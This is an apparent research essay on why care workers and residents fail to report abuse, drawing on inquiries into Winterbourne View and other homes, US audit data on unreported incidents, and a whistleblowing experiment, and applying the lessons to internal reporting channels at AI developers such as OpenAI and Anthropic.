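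Terry Bryan, a nurse, started work at Winterbourne View hospital on 15 August 2010. On 11 October he sent the acting manager an email entitled "I've had enough". It described staff who used threats to control patients and who had restrained a woman while she lay still on the floor with her arms out. The acting manager mentioned the email to the council's adult safeguarding team on 26 October and forwarded it on the 28th. The team replied the next day that the email couldn't be ignored, but then had difficulty arranging a meeting with the hospital. By the time the team sent the email to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, on 29 November, Bryan had left. He wrote to the regulator himself on 6 December and telephoned on the 31st, when he learned that his complaint had gone to the hospital's inspector.

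Nobody at the regulator contacted him. The council thought the acting manager was dealing with the matter, and the regulator assumed Castlebeck or the council was. Castlebeck's managers had also seen the email. Telling more people had not made action more likely, because each could assume someone else was responsible. The abuse continued until May 2011, when the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast film of staff tormenting and assaulting patients. Its undercover reporter had worked at the hospital for five weeks.

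Bryan's warning was one of several. In July 2010 a support worker had written to the acting manager that colleagues were abusing patients on trips outside. The same manager received another email describing "a cultural problem" at the hospital and staff slapping a patient's chest during a restraint. Ashleigh Fox, a newly qualified nurse, later told a newspaper that she had raised each incident she saw and had heard that making a fuss was not "the Castlebeck way". She said that staff who had pinned a patient to the floor were expected to describe this as the patient having had an unsettled day. She also said she had telephoned the regulator, which has no record of the call.

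One report that summer did succeed. On 18 July a support worker saw a colleague hit a patient four times in about ten minutes while helping her to wash and dress, and reported it. The hospital suspended the colleague immediately, told the council the same day and notified the regulator the next day. A court later convicted the colleague. However, the patient's family heard nothing about it until compensation arrived.

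The chain seems to have worked for a plain assault by one person but failed when harm came from the hospital's normal way of working. Between January 2008 and May 2011, police received nine reports of staff harming patients, eight of which concerned physical restraint. Staff were trained in restraint and allowed to use it, so the injuries it caused could pass as accidents. After one patient broke a wrist that July, the hospital told the regulator that the patient had twisted it while struggling. The patient wrote to the managers, describing a slap in the face and a worker slamming the wrist into the floor.

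Deviant norms predict this pattern better than fear does, because staff who feared their colleagues would also have kept quiet about the assault. But a staff member had witnessed the July assault and was willing to give evidence, while many of the complaints about restraint depended on the testimony of patients whom managers routinely disbelieved. The norms and the difference in evidence probably both help explain the pattern. If the same pattern occurs at AI developers, a company might deal promptly with an employee who copies confidential files but respond much less well to a report that its usual way of running tests is unsafe.

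Each outside agency knew only part of what was happening. The council received 40 safeguarding alerts about the hospital in the same period and treated them as separate cases. The police had 29 contacts with it. Patients made 78 visits to accident and emergency departments, where staff had no system for seeing earlier visits. Flynn argues that the council and the regulator might have responded with proper urgency if they had known about all the warnings other agencies had. Collecting reports in one place would have addressed this, but it would have done little about the council's failure to connect the 40 alerts it already had.

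The Care Quality Commission's *Our role in Winterbourne View and the changes we will make* (2012) admits failings in how the regulator involved whistleblowers. The regulator set up a specialist team to follow up every contact. According to its chair, quoted in a news report, *Winterbourne View Hospital serious case review*, contacts from whistleblowers rose from about 50 a month before the scandal to more than 500. The increase suggests that many care workers had been withholding concerns. But the television coverage and the new team came at about the same time, so it is unclear which of them persuaded people to call. The figures also don't show how many of the calls concerned real abuse.

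### Did staff inform on one another?

Mutual surveillance has the least support of the four mechanisms. Witnesses in Cambridge's case described intimidation rather than staff informing on one another. They said the principal alleged abuser cross-questioned staff, shouted at managers, and used verbal abuse and implied threats of violence. One worker understood that breaking confidence would be seen as a betrayal of racial identity. People who challenged low standards were accused of racism, as were neighbours who complained about events at the house.

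The London home was a case of intimidation by one person, with some help from a core group. None of the witnesses the paper quotes describes colleagues informing on one another. If anything, the cross-questioning suggests they didn't, since someone with reliable informants would have less need to interrogate people. Other inquiries may have better evidence, but without it, "mutual surveillance" is too strong a term for what happened in this home.

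Green (2001), in *Analysing the sexual abuse of children by workers in residential care homes*, found similar intimidation in a broader study. Abusers often controlled and derided their colleagues to keep them loyal or to make them too frightened and demoralised to complain. In some homes, abusers also gave certain children privileges and power over the rest. At Winterbourne View, staff listened in on patients' telephone calls. The surveillance in these accounts was mostly of residents.

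Whether people fear one powerful colleague or a network of informants changes what the care model predicts for AI developers. If they fear one colleague, they should start reporting when that colleague goes on leave or changes teams, and should keep quiet mainly about things that would embarrass them. A network of informants would keep working when one member was away. Intimidation by one person is also simpler to remedy, because a reporting channel only has to bypass that person. A team leader who decides on promotions and access to computing power could frighten people without watching anyone, though no evidence from care homes shows that any do.

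### Newcomers who saw it and newcomers who didn't

In these cases, some newcomers failed to recognise abuse and others exposed it. In the London home, one recruit with no experience of care work worked for three months without training and had to do sleep-in duty alone after two weeks. Witnesses told the panel that they had seen things they only later knew to be abuse. By contrast, the complainants Wardhaugh and Wilding described were mostly students, juniors and other outsiders. The Winterbourne View case is a rough check on the earlier suggestion that being new to the group and being new to the work have different effects.

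| Who | New to the place? | Trained for the work? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits in the London home | Yes | No | Recognised the abuse late |
| Core group in the London home | No | Experienced, in an older institution | Kept the abuse going |
| Bryan | Yes, about eight weeks | Yes, as a nurse | Wrote to the acting manager, then to the regulator |
| Fox | Yes, a few weeks | Yes, newly qualified as a nurse | Says she raised every incident |
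| A nurse who resigned in November 2010 | Yes, on probation | Yes, in mental health | Said that staff restrained patients too often and for the wrong reasons |
| Support worker who reported the July assault | Unknown | Unknown | Reported it |

The trained newcomers objected within weeks or months, as the distinction predicts. Fox had hardly any experience, so a recent education seems to have been enough. The nurse who resigned had trained in a different field from most of her colleagues, which may have helped her to recognise that their practices were only habits. Her managers were investigating her capability by then. They complained, among other things, that she did not take part in restraints and was negative towards staff, which looks like retaliation. They also complained that she did not keep to the required levels of observation, which may have been a real fault.

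The support worker in the last row makes the role of training less clear, because nobody needs a nursing qualification to see that hitting a patient is wrong. Training probably matters more when the practice has an official name and a technique, because an untrained person can't tell whether a restraint is necessary. A new graduate at an AI developer may similarly recognise an obvious breach but be unable to judge whether the safeguards around a hacking test are adequate.

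Experience did not protect anyone in the London home, where the core group had worked together in an old institution and kept using its methods in the new house. What recruits learned in their last job matters more than how long they worked there. The table's six rows are too few to prove much. Bryan and Fox are well known because they later approached outsiders, and the table omits any trained nurse who joined in the same year and said nothing.

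### Missing witnesses and hindsight

The Abuse in Care Royal Commission of Inquiry acknowledges that its cases may not be typical. It says the institutions and foster homes it examined were seriously flawed, but many others may have kept people safe.

Green made a partial comparison by including homes where no sexual abuse had taken place. The fieldwork, between 1994 and 1997, involved two years in two children's homes and 103 formal interviews, which touched on at least 100 settings. The results supported earlier findings that vetting, supervision, training and support matter, so those conclusions don't rest on scandals alone. However, only two of the seven local authorities that Green approached allowed the research. Authorities with something to hide were presumably more likely to refuse, and Green does not claim that the homes were representative.

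Inquiries also often lack testimony from the people who know most. In the London case, the residents could not give interviews, and both families declined on legal advice. The panel did not contact those accused, for political and legal reasons. Its account of the main alleged abuser therefore comes from colleagues and managers, some of whom had failed to report what they saw. Those who had not reported had reason to stress how frightening that person was, because fear excused their silence. The colleagues' and managers' accounts agree and may well be accurate, but nobody asked the alleged abuser to respond to them.

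Flynn relied on information from Castlebeck and the public agencies, and on contact with five former patients and 12 families. The review describes the records as fragmentary, "only a glimpse" of what passed between the hospital and outsiders. Castlebeck's own review left out its response to Bryan's email, so the decisions that matter most for a study of reporting are the hardest to reconstruct. The pindown inquiry had about 150,000 pages of documents, 400 log books and oral evidence from 50 current and former staff of the department, far more than Flynn had. It is the best evidence of the four on how staff saw their own conduct, and it describes a regime they scarcely hid.

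Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In the London home, neighbours complained, the rooms were in poor condition and staff got on badly with managers. Cambridge treats these as signs that auditors should have acted on, but accepts that none indicates abuse by itself. The 40 alerts in 41 months at Winterbourne View are similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many a well-run hospital for similar patients would produce. A hospital whose staff reported everything might produce more.

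### Smith's objection

In *Historical abuse in residential child care*, Smith (2008) rejects much of what inquiries have led people to believe. He had worked in the field for almost 20 years without a hint of systematic abuse when schools and people he knew well began to face allegations, many of which did not fit the basic facts. In his view, inquiries establish a "master narrative" with stock villains and heroes, in which abusers get through lax recruitment, managers cover up for them, and a whistleblower of exceptional character exposes the abuse and the cover-up. He lists Stein's work as an example of this narrative.

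Smith accepts that some children suffered abuse but argues that the evidence of its extent is weak, because it comes largely from calls to helplines and small studies. One Scottish advocacy group closed a helpline for victims of past abuse after a single call in three months. Standards have also changed. A 1981 government report told staff they need not feel guilty about giving a provocative child a "quick clout", for which a court might now convict them.

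He is most worried about false allegations. In a method called trawling, the police start from one allegation and visit former residents of the home to ask whether the same person abused them, sometimes mentioning compensation. Courts can then treat the separate accounts as corroborating one another. A parliamentary committee warned in 2002 that such investigations had produced a new kind of miscarriage of justice. In Nova Scotia, a compensation scheme paid many people before officials discovered that a sizable proportion had never lived in the institutions.

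David Whelan of Former Boys and Girls Abused (FBGA), a Scottish survivors' group, replies that Smith ignores how many people the courts convicted. The man who targeted Whelan went to prison in 2002. Smith would presumably answer that a conviction proves little if the evidence came from trawling. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the allegations have support other than late testimony, and in three of the four English cases they do. Staff recorded pindown in their own log books, a reporter filmed the abuse at Winterbourne View, and the London resident spoke up at the time, leading the provider to dismiss staff for gross misconduct. Smith's argument is stronger against Lambeth's 705 complaints, but the evidence of the council's silence towards the coroner in 1977 doesn't depend on them.

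Few calls to a helpline are also poor evidence that little abuse happened, for the same reason that a low count of incidents is. Smith says it "defies comprehension" that whole staff groups who remember a home fondly were all stupid or complicit, but the theories of silence don't assume that they were either. Pindown's staff could believe that they were treating difficult children, and a worker on another shift may have seen nothing.

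Swain (2015), in *Giving Voice To Narratives*, takes a position between the two, arguing that testimony to Australian inquiries shows how people experienced abuse but doesn't give a factual account of institutional life. A court would need more, but the testimony is still useful for learning why people did not tell anyone.

Smith's doubts are more convincing on two other points. First, he shows that inquiries are a poor guide to how common abuse was, which matters to anyone estimating the risk at AI developers. Second, people studying failed reporting can easily assume that every report is true. At Winterbourne View, a patient alleged in August 2010 that a staff member had threatened to punch him, but investigators found that the person had not been at work on or around that day. Staff will learn to fear a reporting system that doesn't also handle such cases fairly.

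Smith also describes how ordinary homes changed in response to scandal. At one in England, staff kept three daily logs and made an entry if a child got up for a glass of water in the night. The home had to store the logs for at least 75 years, partly in case a child accused a care worker. Such logs might help to settle a later allegation, but the staff who used pindown also kept log books, and for six years nobody who read them stopped the practice.

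## Surveys, audits and experiments on who reports

Some researchers have studied samples of staff, survivors or medical records instead of starting from a scandal. This lets them examine ordinary services as well as notorious ones, and some have calculated the share of incidents that nobody reported.

### What staff recognise as abuse

In *Staff understandings of abuse and poor practice in residential settings*, 56 care workers and frontline managers heard nine scenarios. For each scenario, at least one person chose "reasonable practice", at least one "poor practice" and at least one "abuse". Large majorities still agreed on some scenarios. For example, 91% thought it reasonable for a resident to save for a holiday, and 82% thought it abusive to expect residents to pay towards a staff member's leaving present.

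Another scenario, included as an example of institutional abuse, described a resident who missed a birthday celebration at the pub because the home was short of staff. Thirty-two percent of staff found this reasonable, and one remarked "that's life". Of the scenarios that people with learning disabilities had judged unacceptable, this was the one staff most often called reasonable. One scenario can't establish a pattern, but the result fits what happened at Winterbourne View, where managers responded faster to a blow than to harmful restraint.

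Managers answered much as support workers did, so a worker who took a doubtful case to a manager would have got little more than a second opinion. Disagreement may be wider than these interviews show. Two large for-profit companies and several owner-managed homes refused to take part, although the researchers offered to pay for their staff's time. It is also easier to judge a scenario in an interview than to notice it during a busy shift.

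### Fear among staff and children

Calcraft (2005), in *Blowing the Whistle on Abuse of Adults with Learning Disabilities*, studied people who had reported abuse or poor practice. The research was for the Ann Craft Trust, a charity that works to protect people with learning disabilities. Calcraft sent questionnaires to 183 service providers, and 20% replied, including only one private company. She also ran six focus groups and interviewed 15 people, eight of them whistleblowers. Employers chose most of the cases, which mainly involved rough handling and misuse of restraint. The sample therefore favours reports that employers were willing to discuss, and other whistleblowers may have fared worse.

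Even so, several had a bad time. After police came to the unit and asked for one of them by name, colleagues avoided sharing shifts with her. Another moved to a new workplace and found that the employer had already sent the accused colleague there. A third said she would never report again.

Some of the distress came from rules that protect people. Managers told whistleblowers not to discuss a case with colleagues, who were often their friends, and could tell them little about the result. In one case, the manager found too little evidence of intentional abuse, and the accused worker returned. The whistleblower heard only that managers had dealt with it "appropriately", so to them a fair procedure looked much like indifference.

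Calcraft also cites Beardshaw's 1981 survey of nursing students. Fewer than a quarter felt they could report malpractice without harming their careers, and only half were confident that reporting it would make it stop. More students therefore feared for their careers than doubted that reporting would work, though many must have had both concerns.

Residents have their own reasons for not reporting abuse. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) ran the Truth Project, which invited survivors in England and Wales to describe their abuse. According to IICSA's *Child sexual abuse in the context of children’s homes and residential care*, 42% of participants abused in residential care told someone at the time. They often told someone in authority at the home, who usually denied, minimised or deflected the claim.

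IICSA's *Victims and survivors tell Inquiry physical and sexual abuse was endemic*, which draws on almost 200 accounts, gives some of the reasons survivors did not disclose abuse. Fear of retribution kept 19% of survivors silent, and 14% worried about getting into trouble. Even if nobody gave both reasons, they would account for only 33% of survivors, while 58% did not disclose the abuse. Some of the others expected that nobody would believe them.

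Half of the participants knew of another victim in the same home, compared with 30% of survivors abused in other settings. The gap may reflect how openly some abusers behaved, or only that children in a home live close together. The participants had chosen to come forward, and most described abuse from the 1970s or earlier, so IICSA warns against using their accounts to judge homes today.

### Checking reports against hospital records

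Interviews can't show how many incidents go unreported. To measure that, researchers need a list of incidents from someone other than the people who should have reported them. Auditors at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got such a list from hospital bills.

When an American nursing home resident goes into hospital, the hospital sends the insurer a claim with codes for the injury and its cause. The nursing home must separately send the government an assessment, which includes any serious fall. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), auditors matched the two records in four steps:

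1. They searched a year of claims under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, for falls that had caused fractures, dislocations or certain head injuries.
2. They kept the cases in which a nursing home had discharged the patient within a day of the hospital admission.
3. They looked up the assessment that the home had completed on discharge.
4. If it recorded no fall with major injury, they counted the fall as unreported.

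Hospital claims showed 42,236 falls, of which the nursing homes had not reported 18,369. Checking the homes' reports against hospital claims works because hospital staff write the claims and have no stake in a home's reputation. It probably misses some falls, since hospitals don't always code the cause of an injury.

The inspector general's staff have used similar methods elsewhere. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) covers agencies that send staff to people's homes. For hospitals, bills would not have been independent of the people under scrutiny. ACP Hospitalist's *One-quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm, government report finds* (2022) describes how reviewers instead read the medical records of a random sample of 770 patients in two stages. They then asked the hospitals which of the harmful events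 their own systems had captured. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that the hospitals supplied information on 266 of the 299 events. Auditors also matched emergency-room claims to incident reports from group homes for people with developmental disabilities in Connecticut, Massachusetts and, according to the Portland Press Herald, Maine.

| Who should have reported | Independent record | What auditors looked for | Share unreported |
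|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Hospital claims | 42,236 falls with major injury | 43% |
| Home health agencies | Hospital claims | Falls with major injury | 55% |
| Hospitals | Patients' medical records | 266 harmful events | 49% |
| Care providers in Maine | Emergency-room claims | 2,243 serious incidents | 34% |
| Group homes in Connecticut, first audit | Emergency-room claims | 176 serious incidents | 14% |

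Comparing these rates doesn't show which settings are more honest, because the incidents and the reporting rules differ. An emergency-room visit is hard to overlook, but hospital staff may mistake a harmful side effect for part of the patient's illness. Even so, homes failed to report a substantial share of obvious incidents that they clearly had a duty to report.

The auditors did not study why nursing homes left falls out, but their figures suggest that protecting published ratings was not the main reason. The falls of long-stay residents count towards a home's star rating, and homes failed to report only 27% of those, against 54% for people who stayed 100 days or less. Homes that were mainly protecting their ratings would have left out more of the long-stay falls. They may have reported more of them because staff know long-term residents better. For-profit homes failed to report more falls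 (45%) than government-owned ones (33%), which would fit a ratings motive, but location made a larger difference than ownership. Homes failed to report 21% of falls in South Dakota and 64% in Washington, DC.

Matching can also show where a report got lost. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Connecticut Implemented Our Prior Audit Recommendations* (2023) states that, in the first audit there, group homes had reported 152 of 176 serious incidents to the state's disability department, which passed only one of them to the agency responsible for investigating abuse. The Inspector General's overview of the audits, *Group Homes*, says that up to 99% of such incidents did not reach the appropriate authorities. That figure comes from Connecticut, where most of the failure was in the state department, so it does not show that homes hid nearly everything. The 151 incidents that the department did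 not pass on may not all have involved abuse.

Hospitals also failed to pass on some reports at the last step, disclosure to outside bodies. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to disclose 15 of the 94 harmful events they had captured, but they disclosed only five of those 15.

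### Why a low count misleads

Suppose staff in one unit report 60 of 100 incidents, while staff in another report 20 of 200. The second unit would look three times as safe to anyone comparing the number of reports, even though it had twice as many incidents.

An independent record can correct this mistake. Suppose auditors search both units' records and find half of the incidents in each. In the first unit they find 50 incidents, of which staff had reported 30, so the reporting rate is 60%. Dividing the unit's 60 reports by 0.6 gives the true total of 100. In the second unit they find 100 incidents, of which staff had reported 10, so the rate is 10%. Dividing that unit's 20 reports by 0.1 gives the true total of 200.

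This calculation assumes that the search is equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. If staff who conceal an incident also keep it out of the records, the auditors will find mostly the incidents that staff reported, and their estimate of the reporting rate will be too high. At an AI developer, system logs could be used in place of the hospital claims, but only if the people whose conduct is in question can't edit them or switch them off.

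American nursing homes have much the same problem as the two invented units. A public website lists the share of each home's long-stay residents who had a serious fall. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that homes with the lowest published rates (2% or less) had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the audit, while those with the highest (5% or more) had missed about one-third. A large New York home had the top overall rating, five stars, and a published fall rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%. The home had reported three of the 13 serious falls that auditors found there.

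This pattern is partly arithmetic, because the published rate comes from the homes' own reports. A home that leaves out falls lowers its rate, whether through carelessness or deceit. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that homes with low rates are dishonest, but families can't rely on the rates to choose between homes.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight hospital units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected error in units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. She concluded that nurses in the higher-rated units were more willing to discuss mistakes, so researchers learned of more of them. A colleague who did not know the error rates observed the units and independently found that they differed in how openly people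 talked about errors.

Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson had no complete count of the errors in each. The better-led units might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. Still, her explanation that staff under good managers are more willing to report mistakes is more plausible than the idea that good managers cause them. A rise in reports after a change of manager may therefore be a good sign.

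### Predicted and actual whistleblowing

Asking people whether they would report wrongdoing is a poor way to predict whether they will. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter at a Dutch university told students individually about a fictitious plan for a sensory deprivation study and said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading other students to take part, without mentioning the dangers. He then left the student alone for a few minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to a research committee.

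Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message and reported nothing. Another 21 (14%) refused to write it but did not report the study, and 14 (9%) reported it. The researchers also described the situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked what they would do. About 65% of this group predicted they would report the study, and fewer than 4% thought they would comply.

Even if 65% of staff promise in a survey to speak up, very few may therefore do so. The people who made the predictions were probably sincere, but they did not have an authority figure in front of them waiting for a message. Personality questionnaires barely distinguished the students who reported from the rest, so an employer would struggle to solve the problem by hiring people of strong character.

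More than nine in ten of these students reported nothing, although they could report anonymously and had no long-standing colleagues to fear and no career at stake in the laboratory. Ordinary deference to the person in charge can evidently keep many people silent without any of the four mechanisms from residential care.

The experiment may also underestimate how many people eventually report, because the students had only minutes to decide. One of Calcraft's whistleblowers saw a colleague assault a resident and told the manager the same day. When the manager did nothing, the worker phoned her mother and a former employer for advice, then took the complaint outside the organization. Some of the Dutch students might also have reported the study after talking to someone at home.

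### Whether reforms raised reporting

The Massachusetts audits are the best test of a reform in this group because auditors measured reporting before and after it. The law already required staff in the state's group homes to report suspected abuse to the independent Disabled Persons Protection Commission. After the first audit, the state wrote clearer examples of what to report, trained staff and began checking incident reports against insurance claims.

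The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Massachusetts Implemented Our Prior Audit Recommendations* (2022) shows that homes failed to report 15% of serious incidents in the first audit and 7% in the second. The share of reasonable suspicions of abuse that never reached the commission fell only from 58.3% to 54.5%.

If a home doesn't report an emergency-room visit, the state can now find out from the hospital's claim. A suspicion leaves no such record. Someone has to judge that a colleague may have caused an injury and say so. The auditors suggested a simpler reason, that staff had to take the training only once. The state has since made it annual.

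The 54.5% is uncertain because it leaves out incidents that officials could not judge. The second audit covered 142 incidents, of which 25 had reached the commission. Auditors showed the commission the other 117, and its officials said that 30 should have reached them, 37 need not have, and 50 were impossible to judge. Adding the 30 to the 25 gives 55 reportable suspicions, of which 30 (54.5%) had gone unreported. If all 50 unclear cases should also have been reported, the figure would be 80 of 105, or 76%.

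The state's disability department accepted only nine of the 30 cases. By its standard, staff had failed to report nine of 34 suspicions, or 26%. The department and the commission had run the training together but disagreed about 21 of the 30 cases, so the care workers who attended probably did not come away with a clear rule about what to report.

People outside the homes also made many of the reports that arrived. Hospitals made 12 of the 25, and group homes made eight. In two further cases, staff wrote in an incident report that the home had told the commission or was about to, but the home never did.

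Connecticut's improvement is harder to interpret. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 24 unreported serious incidents in the first audit and three in the second, and called the change significant. Between the audits, the state stopped counting most injuries that needed only emergency-room treatment. Six of the first audit's 176 incidents would have qualified under the new definition. Of the 57 hospital claims that auditors checked the second time, three met the definition, and the homes had reported none of them.

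*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report from the HHS Office of Inspector General, estimated that American hospitals captured 14% of harmful events in 2008. A later study put the share at about half in 2018. Some of that rise may be real, but the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other monitoring systems, so it doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report.

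Western Australia provides evidence on mandatory reporting laws from outside residential care. In 2009, the state began requiring certain professionals, including teachers and doctors, to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compared the years before and after. Reports by those professionals rose to 3.7 times their earlier level, and the number of cases that investigators confirmed doubled. The rise in confirmed cases matters more, because a legal threat alone could have produced many baseless reports. The study had no comparison state, however, so greater public attention to abuse could explain part of both increases.

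The Australian and Massachusetts results suggest that a legal duty to report can bring in many more reports and still leave a large share of suspicions unreported. The Australian law applied mostly to people reporting harm by someone outside their workplace, and a care worker who reports a colleague has more to lose.

Since 2016, health service organisations in England have had to appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who hear concerns from staff outside the usual line of management. Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 25,000 in 2022–23. However, the share of health service staff who felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them stayed near 62% in the annual staff surveys from 2021 to 2023.

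The growth in cases shows that staff used the guardians, but not whether staff reported a larger share of their concerns. Nobody knows how many concerns they had, and some who approached a guardian might otherwise have gone to a manager. Survey answers are also a weak guide to behaviour, as the Dutch students demonstrated. A better test would compare reports with an independent record before and after a guardian's appointment, as the Massachusetts auditors did for their state's reforms.

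### Evidence on the four mechanisms

Deviant norms are the best-supported explanation for non-reporting, mainly because of hospital data. In the 2008 sample, staff did not consider 61% of harmful events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Ten years later, hospital staff explained 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept damage to the O-rings.

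A more innocent explanation is that some treatments harm people even when everyone does the job well. ACP Hospitalist reports that reviewers judged only 43% of the harmful events preventable. Hospital staff may also find it easier to tell an auditor that an event didn't count than that somebody was afraid to report it. The more specific prediction, that newcomers object to practices long-serving staff accept, remains untested here. The researchers who interviewed the 56 care workers compared managers with support workers, but not recent recruits with people who had worked in care for 20 years.

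The evidence on mutual surveillance is thin and mixed. Trainers told Calcraft that care workers often waited for a break to raise a concern, or phoned weeks after the course, perhaps because they didn't want colleagues to hear. But one trainer had noticed that workers spoke more readily when several people from the same workplace attended, because there was "safety in numbers". People who expected their colleagues to inform on them would speak less readily in front of them. A whistleblower described staff who watched one another's backs and closed ranks, which is solidarity against outsiders rather than informing.

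In another case, an anonymous letter with very little detail led a manager to interview a home's staff, who all gave consistent accounts of a colleague's inappropriate behaviour. Presumably they could have talked all along, but nobody outside the team had asked them.

Edmondson's study of eight units is the closest thing to evidence that weak supervision discourages reporting. Nurses with better managers were more open about errors. The Truth Project's participants also described poor supervision, which IICSA includes among six conditions that helped abusers. Their accounts explain how abuse became possible better than they explain why colleagues kept quiet. The inspector general's staff sorted nursing homes by size, owner and location, but had no measure of how often a manager was on the floor.

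Connecticut provides the most direct evidence on inexperienced hiring. The second audit found that group homes had failed to report 163 of 1,813 possible cases of abuse or neglect (9%), and auditors interviewed officials from 11 of the 45 homes responsible. All 11 said some staff had cared for residents before completing their training in abuse and neglect. Four said new employees left before finishing it. At the time, the state gave new staff six months to complete the course, and more than 42% of direct support staff left their jobs each year.

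But the auditors conducted interviews only at homes that had failed to report a case. Because turnover was so high across the state, many homes that reported every case must also have relied on untrained newcomers. If they did so just as often, inexperience does not explain the missing reports.

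## Reporting rules and channels at AI developers

Massachusetts requires group-home staff themselves to report suspected abuse. The new American laws on AI instead require the developer to report incidents, and they protect employees who choose to speak up. A developer can report only what its managers know, so its reporting depends heavily on its internal channels. Outsiders know about these channels mostly from the companies' own documents, which can show that a channel exists but not that anyone uses it safely.

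### Two routes at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns that a team has switched off monitoring for some AI agents to save time. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), what happens next depends on the kind of problem. If the team deliberately broke a company safety rule, that is misconduct. If the rules allowed the shortcut, or there were no rules about it, the engineer has an "AI safety concern", a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

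A misconduct report follows these steps:

1. The engineer tells a manager, HR, the legal team, security investigators, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing.
2. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
3. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator settles the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
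5. The engineer gets an update within 30 days of the report, barring special circumstances, and hears when the case closes.
6. In some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may ask 30 to 45 days later whether the engineer has suffered for reporting.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, because judging them often takes a lot of background knowledge. An engineer who is uncomfortable with that can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation. Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline.

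AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the new deadlines and credits OpenAI with at least partly addressing eight of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. But the deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. Concerns about practices that the company permits go through a looser procedure, which could reproduce the gap at Winterbourne View between plain assault and harmful restraint. A looser procedure may be reasonable for these concerns, because a safety dispute often has no culprit and a formal investigation might discourage honest argument, but neither reason explains why it has no deadlines.

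Compliance's task in these reviews is to find out whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. In NASA's decisions about the O-rings, the right people were involved, but they perhaps lacked enough information, because top managers saw so little of the engineers' evidence. Compliance could miss a similar problem if it only checks who approved the decision and doesn't ask to see the full technical evidence.

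OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is likely to cause disputes, as the case of the nurse who resigned from Winterbourne View suggests. OpenAI also promises that it can't trace anonymous reports through the Integrity Line's metadata. But if only four people knew about the monitoring, the content of the report may identify the engineer. AIWI adds that employees may be unable to enforce the company's promises in court, because standard American contracts let employers dismiss staff at will.

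The engineer can also report to a government agency or Congress without telling OpenAI. The policy names the California attorney general's hotline as one option. Going to a journalist is much riskier, since OpenAI lists media leaks as a form of misconduct. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union describes when the law may protect public disclosure, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

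### What other developers have published

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a much narrower document. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of wrongdoing. It also committed to checking whether people follow the policy, partly through external reviews, which AIWI considers a first among leading developers.

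AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven developers, found wide differences in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of the people who assess reports. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published more detailed comparisons. The table draws on the two policies, FLI's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and companies' survey answers in FLI's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The scores, out of 10, come from FLI's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies.

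| Developer | Published policy, January 2026 | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Manager, Compliance, HR, legal or security staff | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Board, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Yes | 4.9 |
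| Meta | No, only a code of conduct | Channels in the code, including a hotline | Yes | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | Manager, legal or HR | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards | 1.0 |

Three Chinese developers scored even lower, with Alibaba at 0.5 and DeepSeek and Z.ai at zero. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing, so its score reflects a lack of disclosure more than a lack of reporting channels.

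OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 7 or 8 for their reporting channels, but between 1 and 3 for how they investigate reports and 0 or 1 for how they check that the system works. They explained in some detail how to report a concern, but said very little about what the recipient would do with it. No company got any points for letting staff appeal against an outcome, for watching for retaliation during the following year, or for measuring results. In care homes, much of the damage happened at this later stage, after someone had spoken up.

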